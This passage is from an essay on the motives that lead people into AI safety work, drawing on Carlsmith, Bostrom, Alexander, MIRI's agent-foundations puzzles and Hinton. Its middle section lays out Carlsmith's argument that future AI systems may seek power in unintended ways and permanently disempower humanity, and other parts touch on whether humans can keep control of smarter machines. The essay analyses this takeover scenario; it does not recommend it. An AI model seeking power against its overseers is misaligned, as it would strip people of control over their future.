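Voting raises the same problem. *Why vote?* (Gelman, 2005) estimates that one vote has at best about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. It gives the value of voting as U = p × B − C, where p is that chance, B is the benefit if the vote is decisive, and C is the cost of going to vote. Suppose that the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 330 million Americans (again, invented numbers). A selfish voter gains a thousandth of a cent on average, and should stay at home. For a voter who cares about everyone, the expected benefit is $3,300. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin,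 Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) argues that when people have both selfish and social preferences, the social ones will dominate and make it rational for a typical person to vote. Habit might be enough to explain voting, which takes only an hour or so, but it is a poor explanation for a change of career.

Partial concern also gives people a reason to leave the work to others. Every family would benefit if someone solved alignment, and would benefit almost as much if a stranger did it. Batson and colleagues call this a social dilemma. They cite considerable evidence that many people in such dilemmas do contribute to the group, and they take this as a sign that people care about more than themselves and their favourites.

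### Can partial concern explain the career after all?

One reply is that a single researcher may reduce existential risk by much more than one in ten million. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* gives several estimates in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Its simplest model assumes that growth from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by ten percentage points, so each newcomer averts about ten microdooms. Another model assumes diminishing returns and gives 49. With the same diminishing returns, that figure would fall to about five if the field were ten times as large. The models also assume a risk above 20%, and their author describes them as extremely naive.

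Even if the researcher cut the risk by 49 microdooms, concern for her own circle would not be a reasonable motive for the work. She would save 392,000 expected lives worldwide but only about 0.0005 among her eleven people, about as much as sparing one healthy young adult nine months of ordinary risk of death. To save one expected life in her circle, she would have to cut the risk by nine percentage points on her own. A few people may have believed they could do something like this. Muehlhauser notes that Yudkowsky usually spoke as if MIRI, or something very like it, would build Friendly AI. Concern for family is a reasonable motive for a founder who expects his own small team to settle humanity's fate, but not for the hundredth employee of a large laboratory.

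A better reply is that some people would enjoy the work. In Gelman's formula, a tiny benefit is enough if the cost is zero, and the cost may be zero or less for a programmer who would enjoy alignment and earn as much as in her present job. Fear for her children could then lead her to choose alignment, but she would be choosing between two jobs she already liked, and she would leave when the work became dull. Lifland similarly says in a footnote that people who cared only about themselves or their families would probably do best to enjoy the time they have, which is unlikely to involve working on alignment.

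A parent might instead say that she has a duty to do what she can for her children, however little that is. People do think this way, and the small effect does not prove them wrong. But this is different from the duty in the table, which is to act on one's beliefs. That duty would also move her to act on an equally strong argument about a danger to strangers, while a duty that comes from her relationship with her children would not.

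Identity can also explain why someone chooses a career, even if their work has no large effect on the world. A father may want to be the kind of man who tried to protect his family. If his goal is to see himself that way, Batson and colleagues would class his motive as egoism and would expect anything that gave him the same feeling to satisfy him. They give the example of a student who volunteers at a nursing home to improve her résumé and achieves her goal the first time she enters the building. If the father instead identifies with humanity as a whole, he is no longer partial to his family, and all 800 lives count.

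The remaining objection is that hardly anyone chooses a career by calculating welfare. Alexander told Lifland that if people had to choose between preventing the deaths of everyone they loved and getting chickens bigger cages, such a calculation would not affect their answer. He is surely right about most people, but rationalists are a harder case because Yudkowsky trains readers of his essays to calculate in exactly this kind of situation. A rationalist who took up alignment purely for her family's sake would probably do the calculation sooner or later, and would then need another reason to stay.

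### When self-interest favours building AI

Partial concern may even lead people away from caution. In Bostrom's simplest model, a person has about 40 years left to live, or 1,400 if superintelligence arrives safely and brings medicine that stops ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The model compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk, a delay is often worthwhile, though usually one of less than ten years unless the risk is very high and safety progress slow. He counts only people who already exist, and in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he said he would not argue that this is the correct moral stance.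 It is, though, close to the stance of someone who cares only about herself and her family. She would still want safety research, since she can only enjoy the 1,400 years if the launch succeeds, but she might oppose the long pause that a person thinking of future generations would accept.

William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading effective altruist, raised this possibility in a comment on Alexander's essay. He worried that people recruited through fear for their own lives would realise how much a well-behaved superintelligence could do for them, decide that the risk was small by comparison, and start pushing for faster progress. He also thought that if AI slowed down and the danger receded, they would move on to something other than the next most important problem. He offered no data, but his predictions agree with the last row of the table, and researchers could check them by following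 a group of recruits for ten years.

### Mixed, changing and disguised motives

The four tests work best when a person's motives favor different choices, but in AI safety they often favor the same one. A researcher may be well paid, like the problem, accept the argument, care about humanity and have two children, all of which are reasons to do the work. Her answers to the tests may also depend on degree. She might leave for a cause that did ten times as much good but not for one that did twice as much, or put up with a dull year but not a dull decade. It may then be a mistake to look for a single motive that explains her work. The four labels are still useful as rough descriptions of how she chooses in the situations she is likely to meet, and far-fetched situations should count for less.

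Motives also change. Batson and colleagues treat them as temporary states that depend on circumstances as well as a person's values. They point to people who rescued Jews in Nazi Europe, many of whom began by helping a particular person, often someone they knew, and developed a much wider concern for justice through that work. A father who started working on alignment because he was afraid for his daughter could change in the same way. His reason for staying would then differ from his reason for joining, and a survey that covered only one would miss the other.

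The most serious difficulty is that people deceive themselves. Batson and colleagues consider moral principles especially vulnerable to this, because people can forget a principle when it is inconvenient or convince themselves it does not apply. A duty to act on arguments one cannot refute is particularly easy to escape by finding a refutation.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that for a long time he played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe, and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He could not keep this up after ChatGPT appeared. If someone had asked him years earlier whether he would change course on learning that his research was dangerous, he might sincerely have said yes. But that answer would have been no guide to what he would do, because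 his attachment to the work stopped him from accepting that it was dangerous.

Alignment researchers can make the opposite mistake. A researcher who loves the problem, or whose salary and friendships depend on it, will be slow to accept a refutation of AI risk. To an outsider, she will look just like a colleague who weighed the same refutation fairly and found a flaw in it. A researcher's past choices are therefore better evidence than her answers to hypothetical questions, especially choices that required a sacrifice, such as giving up a project she enjoyed once she no longer believed it mattered.

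## Taking arguments seriously as a route into AI safety

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith first heard about the danger from AI in 2013, from someone he met at a picnic. He laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He then talked to more people and read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines more intelligent than humans. As he recalls in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he still had questions, but the argument seemed strong enough to take seriously. By 2017 he was working at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied existential risk. In 2019 he joined Open Philanthropy full-time to investigate how much weight it should give advanced AI when choosing causes. He left for the AI company Anthropic in November 2025.

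Someone who takes arguments seriously can choose a career because of a conversation. She hears an argument, looks for a mistake and finds none, works out what the conclusion implies for the rest of her life, and then changes what she does. Most people who find nothing wrong with an argument carry on as before. LessWrong's *Taking Ideas Seriously* gives the example of scientists who think carefully about the scientific method but never apply it to their religion or politics. Brennan (2025), in an essay also titled *Taking Ideas Seriously*, describes people who teach a class on the moral necessity of veganism and then go to the cafeteria for a bacon cheeseburger.

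The argument gives people a reason to act only if they care about the outcome, and Carlsmith did. He said he moved to Anthropic because it might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He gave this altruistic reason after almost seven years at a funder with close ties to effective altruism. His career shows how taking arguments seriously can lead someone into AI safety work, but it doesn't show that this happens independently of effective altruism.

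### The argument and its arithmetic

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the core argument in six premises:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build affordable AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it, such as scientific research and persuasion.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use these systems.
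3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
4. Some of the systems people use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will go on until the systems have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

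The probability of each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the probability of all six is the product of the six numbers. Carlsmith gave the first three premises 65%, 80% and 40%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.208

His overall estimate was about 5%, so he gave the last three premises together a chance of roughly one in four. By May 2022 he had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

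Confidence falls quickly when people multiply. If someone is equally confident in all six premises, her confidence in the conclusion will be:

| Confidence in each premise | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |

A person can think each step in the argument is more likely than not and still think the catastrophe is very unlikely, because every step must hold for it to happen. Small changes in their estimates for each step also make a large difference to their estimate of the catastrophe's probability.

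Carlsmith warns that multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can understate the risk. People may fail to assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones. If two premises each have a 50% chance and are certain to be true or false together, the chance of both is 50%, but someone who forgets the connection will get 25%. People also hesitate to call anything 95% likely, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower number. And since AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false, the product is only a minimum for the total risk. However, an argument with only one or two steps can hide how many things have to happen. Carlsmith also felt that such specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and he knew that most of the people he discussed the subject with were unusually worried about it.

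In 2021, Carlsmith acted on a conclusion he thought was probably false. This makes the argument very hard to refute in practice. A critic who persuaded him to lower the probability of the third premise from 40% to 4% would have reduced his overall probability of catastrophe to 0.5%. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, that would still be 40 million expected deaths. Someone who reasons this way will not give up a cause just because it rests on a doubtful premise, and critics of this reasoning think it leaves her open to bad arguments with high stakes.

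### When a convincing argument proves little

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, Scott Alexander recalls a friend complaining that few people have the basic skill of believing valid arguments. Alexander agreed, but a few hours later he decided that it would be terrible if everyone had it. To explain why, he describes reading *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, when he was young and finding it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, as did the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who all contradicted one another even though some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history and should believe the professors.

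Alexander considers this the correct Bayesian response. Bayes' theorem can be written in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a true claim comes with a convincing argument ÷ chance that a false one does)

Suppose an amateur and a specialist each give a strange claim a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, and then both find an argument for it convincing. If the amateur finds arguments for false claims convincing as often as arguments for true ones, his being convinced is no evidence for the claim, and he should stay at 5%. If the specialist is five times as likely to find the argument convincing when the claim is true, she should move to odds of 5 to 19, or about 21%. Alexander thinks nearly everyone would do better, nearly all the time, not to take ideas seriously.

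However, he applies this advice only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and his 2022 essay on existential risk shows that he does not put AI in that category. He also concedes that, although people without this defence are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

Deferring to experts also leads to a different conclusion about AI than it once did. In 2003, when Yudkowsky's institute turned to the problem, someone who deferred to computer science professors would have found very few who were worried. In May 2023, many of the best-known AI scientists signed a statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A cautious person can now take the subject seriously because these scientists do, without judging the argument herself. Willingness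 to trust one's own reasoning over the experts' may therefore explain why the founders entered the field, but it is less needed to explain why people joined after 2023.

### Reasoning past the safeguards

Phil Goetz, a LessWrong writer, has a different worry. He thinks people hold many dangerous beliefs that do no harm because nobody follows them to their conclusions. *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009) begins with the writer A. J. Jacobs, who tried to obey every commandment in the Bible for a year and found many of them impossible, illegal or embarrassing. People who grow up in a religion learn which parts they can ignore, while new converts sometimes try to follow all of it. Goetz compares these learned blind spots to antibodies. A person who learns to reason consistently may lose the blind spots and keep the dangerous belief.

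*Buckets and memetic immune disorders* (2017) restates the problem in logical form. Someone believes P, and careful reasoning convinces her that P implies Q. She now has to believe Q, even if P was a mistake that she had never acted on. But she could equally well decide that Q is absurd and give up P. Goetz's own safeguards would help her do this. He suggests that people distrust conclusions that repel them and take care when they depart from everyone around them, although he thinks most people are already too careful about that.

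Goetz's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and one reader of his post had a simpler explanation for zealous converts. Choosing to convert takes some zeal, so converts would be more zealous than other believers even if nobody had any antibodies.

Another reader applied the idea to MIRI, then known as the Singularity Institute. This reader argued that many people say an African farmer's life is worth as much as their own, and enjoy films in which a small group saves the world, but that almost everyone thought the institute's founders were weird for acting on both ideas. A third reader replied that plenty of people want to save the world, and that the institute seemed weird because its method resembled science fiction. If the second reader was right, the founders had two separate traits, a willingness to act on their beliefs, which is not altruistic in itself, and a belief that everyone's life counts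 equally, which is impartial altruism.

Blind spots can also protect injustice. Goetz notes that early Americans professed that all people were equal while keeping slaves. Brennan argues that slavery would never have ended if nobody had taken ideas seriously, but that the Zizians took ideas seriously too. They were a violent splinter group from the rationalist and EA movements and have been linked to eight deaths. By Brennan's account, they followed a theory of decision-making that required them always to escalate when anyone, including the police, threatened them. The abolitionists and the Zizians both acted consistently on their premises, but the Zizians' premises were bad.

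### Common sense and Pascal's mugger

Nick Beckstead, whose dissertation supplied the effective altruist's case for AI safety work in the previous section, also proposed a check on such arguments. In his 2013 essay *Common Sense as a Prior*, he advised people to start from what a broad coalition of trustworthy people believe, and to move away from it only as far as those people would if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. A long chain of reasoning may contain a mistake its author cannot see, but many sensible people are unlikely to all miss it.

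This rule allows strange conclusions as long as the reasons for them would persuade capable outsiders. A rationalist can check this by explaining the argument to people who have no stake in it. The check works badly when outsiders dismiss the subject before hearing the argument, as many did with AI. Common sense is also based on little experience of machines more intelligent than people. Still, under Beckstead's rule, a rationalist who finds that only other rationalists are convinced should lower her confidence.

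Pascal's mugging is a harder case because the argument depends on arithmetic that rationalists already accept. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward is a good enough reason to believe in God. In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill a vast number of people if he does not get it. Suppose that his victim puts the chance that he is telling the truth at 1 in 10²⁰, and he threatens 10³⁰ people. The expected loss is

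10³⁰ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10¹⁰ lives

or ten billion, so she should hand over the money. If she lowers her estimate, he can name a larger number. She can escape by insisting that the probability falls at least as fast as the number of victims rises, but it is hard to say why it should fall at exactly the rate she needs.

Critics of AI safety sometimes compare it to the mugging, since both involve enormous stakes. The comparison fails for the risk itself, because a probability of 5% or 10% is not tiny. It better fits one researcher's contribution, which the previous section put at one in ten million. But that figure is her share of what a whole field might achieve, as a single vote is a share of an election. The mugger's victim has no such basis for her probability, which is also ten trillion times smaller.

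The mugging shows that people do not act on every argument they cannot refute. Alexander had never heard a coherent argument against it or met anyone who lived by it. According to Brennan, effective altruists generally suspect a mistake when a conclusion is both speculative and fanatical, meaning that it would justify spending everything on a cause with little chance of success. Brennan admits they apply this rule in a rather unprincipled way. If rationalists dismiss the mugger and devote their careers to AI, their habit of taking arguments seriously cannot fully explain their choices. They may have seen a real difference in the probabilities, or they may have been swayed because their friends already worked on AI and nobody they respected acted on the mugger's argument.

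### What Carlsmith concluded and what he felt

For years Carlsmith accepted the case for AI risk without feeling afraid. When he thought about nuclear war he pictured charred cities, but he could not picture an AI catastrophe. He asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute how to imagine it and was told "whirling knives". At first he took his lack of fear as evidence against the argument, since people's instincts are sometimes wiser than their reasoning. *Predictable updating* explains why he came to trust his instincts less. Young soldiers may know that war is terrible and still be shocked by the trenches, and people who have always known they would die can be shocked by a diagnosis.

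His main example concerned GPT-6, a model that did not yet exist. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be frighteningly intelligent. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Her overall estimate should be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

If she cannot imagine how she would feel about such a model, she may write 20% where she should have written 50%, and her total will be only 18%. She could lose money this way. She expects that, if GPT-6 turns out to be frightening, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe will be worth $20 to her, so she might agree now to sell it for $30 in that case. When the model arrives and her estimate jumps to 50%, the ticket is worth $50 to her, but she has to sell it for $30.

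Yudkowsky's conservation of expected evidence is the rule that a person's present confidence must equal the average of the levels she expects to reach later. Carlsmith draws from it a limit on how much anyone can expect their worry to grow. A person should never think it more than 50% likely that her estimate will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If she is at 1% now and thinks she will probably be at 2% or more next year, the average is already above 1% and she should raise her estimate today.

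She may still be able to predict the direction of the change. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill everyone on board, so the chance of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign further down the river. The passengers should expect, with 80% confidence, to pass that point without seeing a sign and raise their estimate to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks that advanced AI will probably arrive and will probably be safe can reasonably expect to become a little more worried first and less worried later.

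Carlsmith found that he had broken the rule himself. He had estimated the risk at 5% and the chance that people would build such systems at 65%, which implied a risk of about 8% if they did. But when he imagined facing machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would justify. He had more than doubled his 5% estimate by May 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared, so the chatbots that later alarmed him cannot have caused the change. He thought new evidence might explain it, but was willing to say that he had simply been wrong.

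An obvious weakness of Carlsmith's method is that fear can also mislead people when a danger feels close. Someone with a phobia of flying will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she should not raise her estimate in advance to match. Carlsmith calls the choice between the present and future viewpoints a judgment call, though he usually trusts his future self, who will have more information.

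Yoshua Bengio's later account of his change of mind fits Carlsmith's theory, since Bengio had known the arguments for years but took them to heart only after ChatGPT appeared. Carlsmith wrote in November 2025 that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's whole future. He thought a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any of these companies try to build superintelligence, but he joined Anthropic anyway to help design the character of its AI, Claude. Bengio shares much of this fear, but in his 2026 essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* he draws the opposite conclusion about where to work.

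### Whether the trait belongs to rationalists

Effective altruists depend on the same disposition. Peter Singer's argument about relieving suffering changes nothing unless readers let it change what they do with their money, and a student who reads it and starts giving away a tenth of her income has gone through the same four steps as Carlsmith. Brennan listed taking ideas seriously among the rationalists' virtues in the essay on cults, and in a later essay listed it among the beliefs that define effective altruism. The later essay also mentions people who read Marx and become Marxists, or who learn about Buddhism, sell their possessions and become monks.

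The trait is therefore distinct from altruism, because people can apply it to almost any premise, but it does not distinguish rationalists from effective altruists. If a researcher says she entered AI safety because she could not refute the argument, one still has to ask what she believed beforehand. She may have started from EA's view that she should compare causes and choose the one that does the most good, or only from a wish to stay alive and a habit of acting on her beliefs, although the previous section showed that one career can do little for one person's survival.

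### Do arguments persuade AI experts?

If arguments bring people into AI safety, people who know those arguments should be more worried than people who do not. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. The survey asked how well they knew certain technical terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. One term was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Carlsmith's argument relies on this idea, so someone who has never heard of it has probably not worked through the argument.

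The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of this term, but the detailed results give 21% as the share who knew it well or fairly well. A table puts the share who had never heard of it, or had only heard of it, at 63%, so at least 37% must have heard of it. The abstract is therefore wrong, though good knowledge of the idea was still rare.

Field found that people who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Other comparisons look more striking. Of the people who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

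Field suggests that scepticism may reflect unfamiliarity with the research more than disagreement with it. But the figures would be the same if people who already found the danger plausible read about it and others did not. Goetz's reader made the same objection about converts. Part of the correlation could come from the safety researchers, about 9% of respondents, who know the terms from their work and probably chose that work because they were worried. Only about 10% of the people invited took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Unfamiliarity also cannot explain every sceptic's view. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who has debated the subject publicly for years, puts the risk at effectively zero.

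The survey also included an experiment, which is better suited to separating the two explanations. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four readings had similar effects. This is weak evidence against the idea that arguments persuade people. The readings took less than five minutes, whereas Carlsmith needed years of conversations and a long book to be persuaded. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

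A more informative experiment would randomly assign several hundred applicants to take a full course on AI risk this year or wait, then compare the two groups' beliefs and jobs. Jobs matter because concern rarely leads to a career in AI safety. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet most of them worked on something else. Thinking that the subject deserved concern therefore doesn't by itself explain why some became safety researchers.

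### Adopting the conclusion without the argument

In 2022 and 2023 many more university clubs, retreats and workshops began introducing people to the risk from AI. Many of the organisers were not experts in AI safety or machine learning, and they wanted to recruit people who would help. Suppose a student joins one of their reading groups. She skims the argument for Carlsmith's third premise, finds it confusing, and says nothing because the discussion leader obviously accepts the conclusion. By the end of term she wants to work on alignment because of an argument she has never tried to refute.

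Deferring to other people can be reasonable, and Alexander recommends it in fields one cannot judge. But he deferred to a whole profession, whereas she is deferring to a dozen people who came together because they were worried about AI. She may also be counting their agreement more than once. Ten friends' shared conclusion would be good evidence if each had examined the argument independently, but if they all took it from the same reading list without checking it, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the list itself. CFAR's complaint that AI safety lacks good collective reasoning would apply to such a group.

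Her mistake will become obvious if the evidence changes. Carlsmith thought it plausible that developers could make a lot of progress towards safety by selecting strongly against any power-seeking they could observe during training. If researchers showed that this worked, a person who had done the multiplication would lower her figure for the third premise and recalculate the total. The student would not know which premise the news affected, and would probably wait to see what her friends thought. A survey might miss this difference, because both might say that the arguments had convinced them.

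Organisers can find out which kind of recruit they have by asking her which premise she doubts most and what would change her mind. They can also set aside time for reading during meetings, have someone summarise the argument before the discussion, and ask for the best case against it. Some students will then decide the argument fails and choose another career, so organisers who measure success by the number of recruits will be tempted to skip these steps.

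## The intellectual challenge of alignment as a motive

Some people may take up alignment because they find its problems interesting, without first accepting an argument that AI is dangerous. Several of these problems resemble the puzzles that draw people to logic, and one of the best known requires no training to follow.

### The agent that takes five dollars

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) begins with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, so he can compare what different button presses would do. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold an accurate model of it, and her own decision is part of it. Standard theories of rational choice fit Alexei, but a real AI system would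 be in Emmy's position.

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants only to get as much money as possible. It knows its own program and knows that it will receive whichever bill it takes. The program first searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. One would expect the search to fail.

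Given enough time, it succeeds. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that if some sentence P has a proof, then P is true. By the theorem, the system can then prove P itself. In symbols, where □ means "there is a proof that":

□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". The argument then runs:

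1. Suppose P has a proof. The search will find it, and the agent will take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true.
5. The agent's own system can prove step 4, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.

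The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. Every step is valid and everything it has proved is true, so further thought will not help. The agent never takes the $10, so it never finds out what would have happened if it had.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making $10 the default and $5 the response to a proof. But if the agent looked for any proof about the payoffs and then took the better option, its choice would depend on which proof it found first. Using probabilities does not help either, because an agent that is certain it will take the $5 assigns zero probability to taking the $10, and has to divide by zero to work out what that choice would be worth.

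A child would take the $10, but when Demski and Garrabrant wrote, nobody had a general theory of how an agent that understands itself should evaluate choices it will not make. A mathematician might spend a weekend on this puzzle because it takes only a few lines to state, the right answer is obvious, and the obvious fixes fail.

### What MIRI offered mathematicians

Demski and Garrabrant worked at MIRI, which spent much of the 2010s trying to interest mathematicians in such questions through research workshops and published lists of open problems. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* grouped the work under headings such as decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts one has not worked out) and Vingean reflection (how to reason about agents more intelligent than oneself). Logicians would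 have recognised several of these topics as close to their own field.

MIRI had chosen technical work partly because it attracted people. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed their strategy with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, and two younger researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic (transcript in MIRI 2014). Muehlhauser said he had switched from strategy to technical research at the beginning of 2013 because nobody else was going to do the technical work, other groups had taken over MIRI's community-building and training, and he expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build the systems. He also thought that technical problems attracted more intelligent people than strategy did and got a better reception from academics. He hoped that people who came for the mathematics would get involved in strategy too, and he was starting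 a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for some workshop participants.

Yudkowsky was even franker about the Löbian obstacle, the problem MIRI was then best known for. An AI that designs its own successor needs some assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove that everything it proves is true, it can prove any statement, including false ones. An agent that relies on proof therefore cannot fully verify a successor that reasons the same way.

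Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI considered this problem a real obstacle to safe AI, though perhaps a small one. Yudkowsky replied that it might not be an obstacle at all. He valued the problem because it was "crisp and mathy" and other people could work on it. He found it extremely hard to separate out any other part of alignment that others could work on.

Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, and Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people who worked on AI. Karnofsky also thought motives need not matter much. He said academics are brilliant at working on a problem once they have picked it, but they pick problems somewhat randomly, and few have the cause neutrality of effective altruists. If good researchers took up AI safety "for whatever reason", he expected them to start thinking about it well.

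A puzzle could therefore attract people who did not share the recruiters' purpose. MIRI's leaders chose the Löbian obstacle for strategic reasons, but a mathematician could work on it because she liked it. MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), which closes an illustrated series on Emmy's difficulties, distinguishes these two motives. It explains that the series presented the difficulties as an intellectual puzzle partly because the arguments for why AI developers need the answers are long. It adds that most researchers on these problems were motivated by the risk from AI, and that curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" for choosing them.

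### What researchers say about their own interest

Chris Olah of Anthropic studies what happens inside neural networks. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, he asks listeners to imagine that an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what these networks do. He says everybody would be rushing to figure out how, and he feels the same pull to answer that question in his own work. However, he was speaking on a podcast about careers that do good, and his remark explains why the subject is fascinating, not why he took the job.

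In 2015, a New Yorker reporter watched Bostrom lead a discussion of whether a continent-wide famine could set off events ending in human extinction. The reporter's article, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, describes Bostrom organising the problem on a whiteboard "with visible pleasure". He had spent years warning about such catastrophes, so his pleasure is not a sign of indifference.

Other people give reasons that have little to do with the puzzle. Carlsmith gave an altruistic reason for joining Anthropic in 2025. *I don't feel emotionally motivated to work on AI safety*, an essay for people who accept the argument but feel no urge to act on it, explains what motivates its author. An aligned superintelligence could solve all the problems that people neglect in order to work on alignment, so the author's concern about those problems now strengthens the wish to help AI go right.

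These accounts are few, and people may leave out the less flattering reasons for staying in a field. *What just happened?*, a critical essay on alignment research, argues that many in the field are slow to consider alternatives because they want to stay in networks that offer power, money and ideological security. None of the safety researchers quoted here says that curiosity alone was enough, though Geoffrey Hinton said something very close to that about building AI.

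### Hinton and the lure of discovery

Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, gave the keynote speech at a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015. Afterwards Bostrom asked him whether he thought AI would be a cause for good. Hinton said he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said, according to The New Yorker, that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The magazine compared this to Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb that when people see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only afterwards.

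Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In a December 2024 interview (Nobel Prize, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024), he said he wished he had worried about the existential threat sooner, and he called for a lot of basic research on whether people can stay in control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Wright (2026), who first interviewed him in 1983, contrasts the exuberant champion of an unfashionable research programme with the sombre man who now warns of extinction.

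His argument about control had barely changed, though. In 2015 he told the reporter that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, except for a baby controlling its mother, and he repeated both points in 2024. But his forecast had changed. In 2015 he expected AI "no sooner than 2070", at least 55 years away. By December 2024 he gave a 50% chance that AI would be smarter than people within four to nineteen years.

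Hinton's later account of his motives is hard to reconcile with the 2015 conversation. TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025) quotes him as saying that while he was helping to develop AI, he thought it would be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks". TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* reports that he would make the same choices again with the same knowledge. He may have been thinking of the 1980s, but by 2015 he was aware of at least one grave risk and continued his work.

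Geoffrey Hinton does not think he was unusual. He told Fortune that AI researchers work on problems they are curious about, such as how to make a computer recognise what is in an image, and do not start from a goal for the future of humanity (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*).

Hinton's curiosity helped him build more capable AI, and so did a habit close to another rationalist virtue, taking arguments seriously. For decades most computer scientists thought neural networks would never work, but Hinton kept working on them. He now advises young researchers not to give up an unpopular idea until they have worked out why it is wrong.

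### What turns curiosity towards safety

Finding out how a neural network recognises cats and making it recognise them better are both good puzzles. A researcher who cares only about the puzzle has no reason to prefer understanding the network to improving it, so anyone who does prefer it must have another motive.

Hinton's case shows that knowing about the danger is not enough to lead someone to safety work. In 2015 he expected AI to do harm, but he thought machines as intelligent as people were half a century away, and he placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless". To choose safety reliably, a curious person probably also needs some concern for the people at risk, a belief that the danger is near enough to matter now, and a belief that her own research could reduce it.

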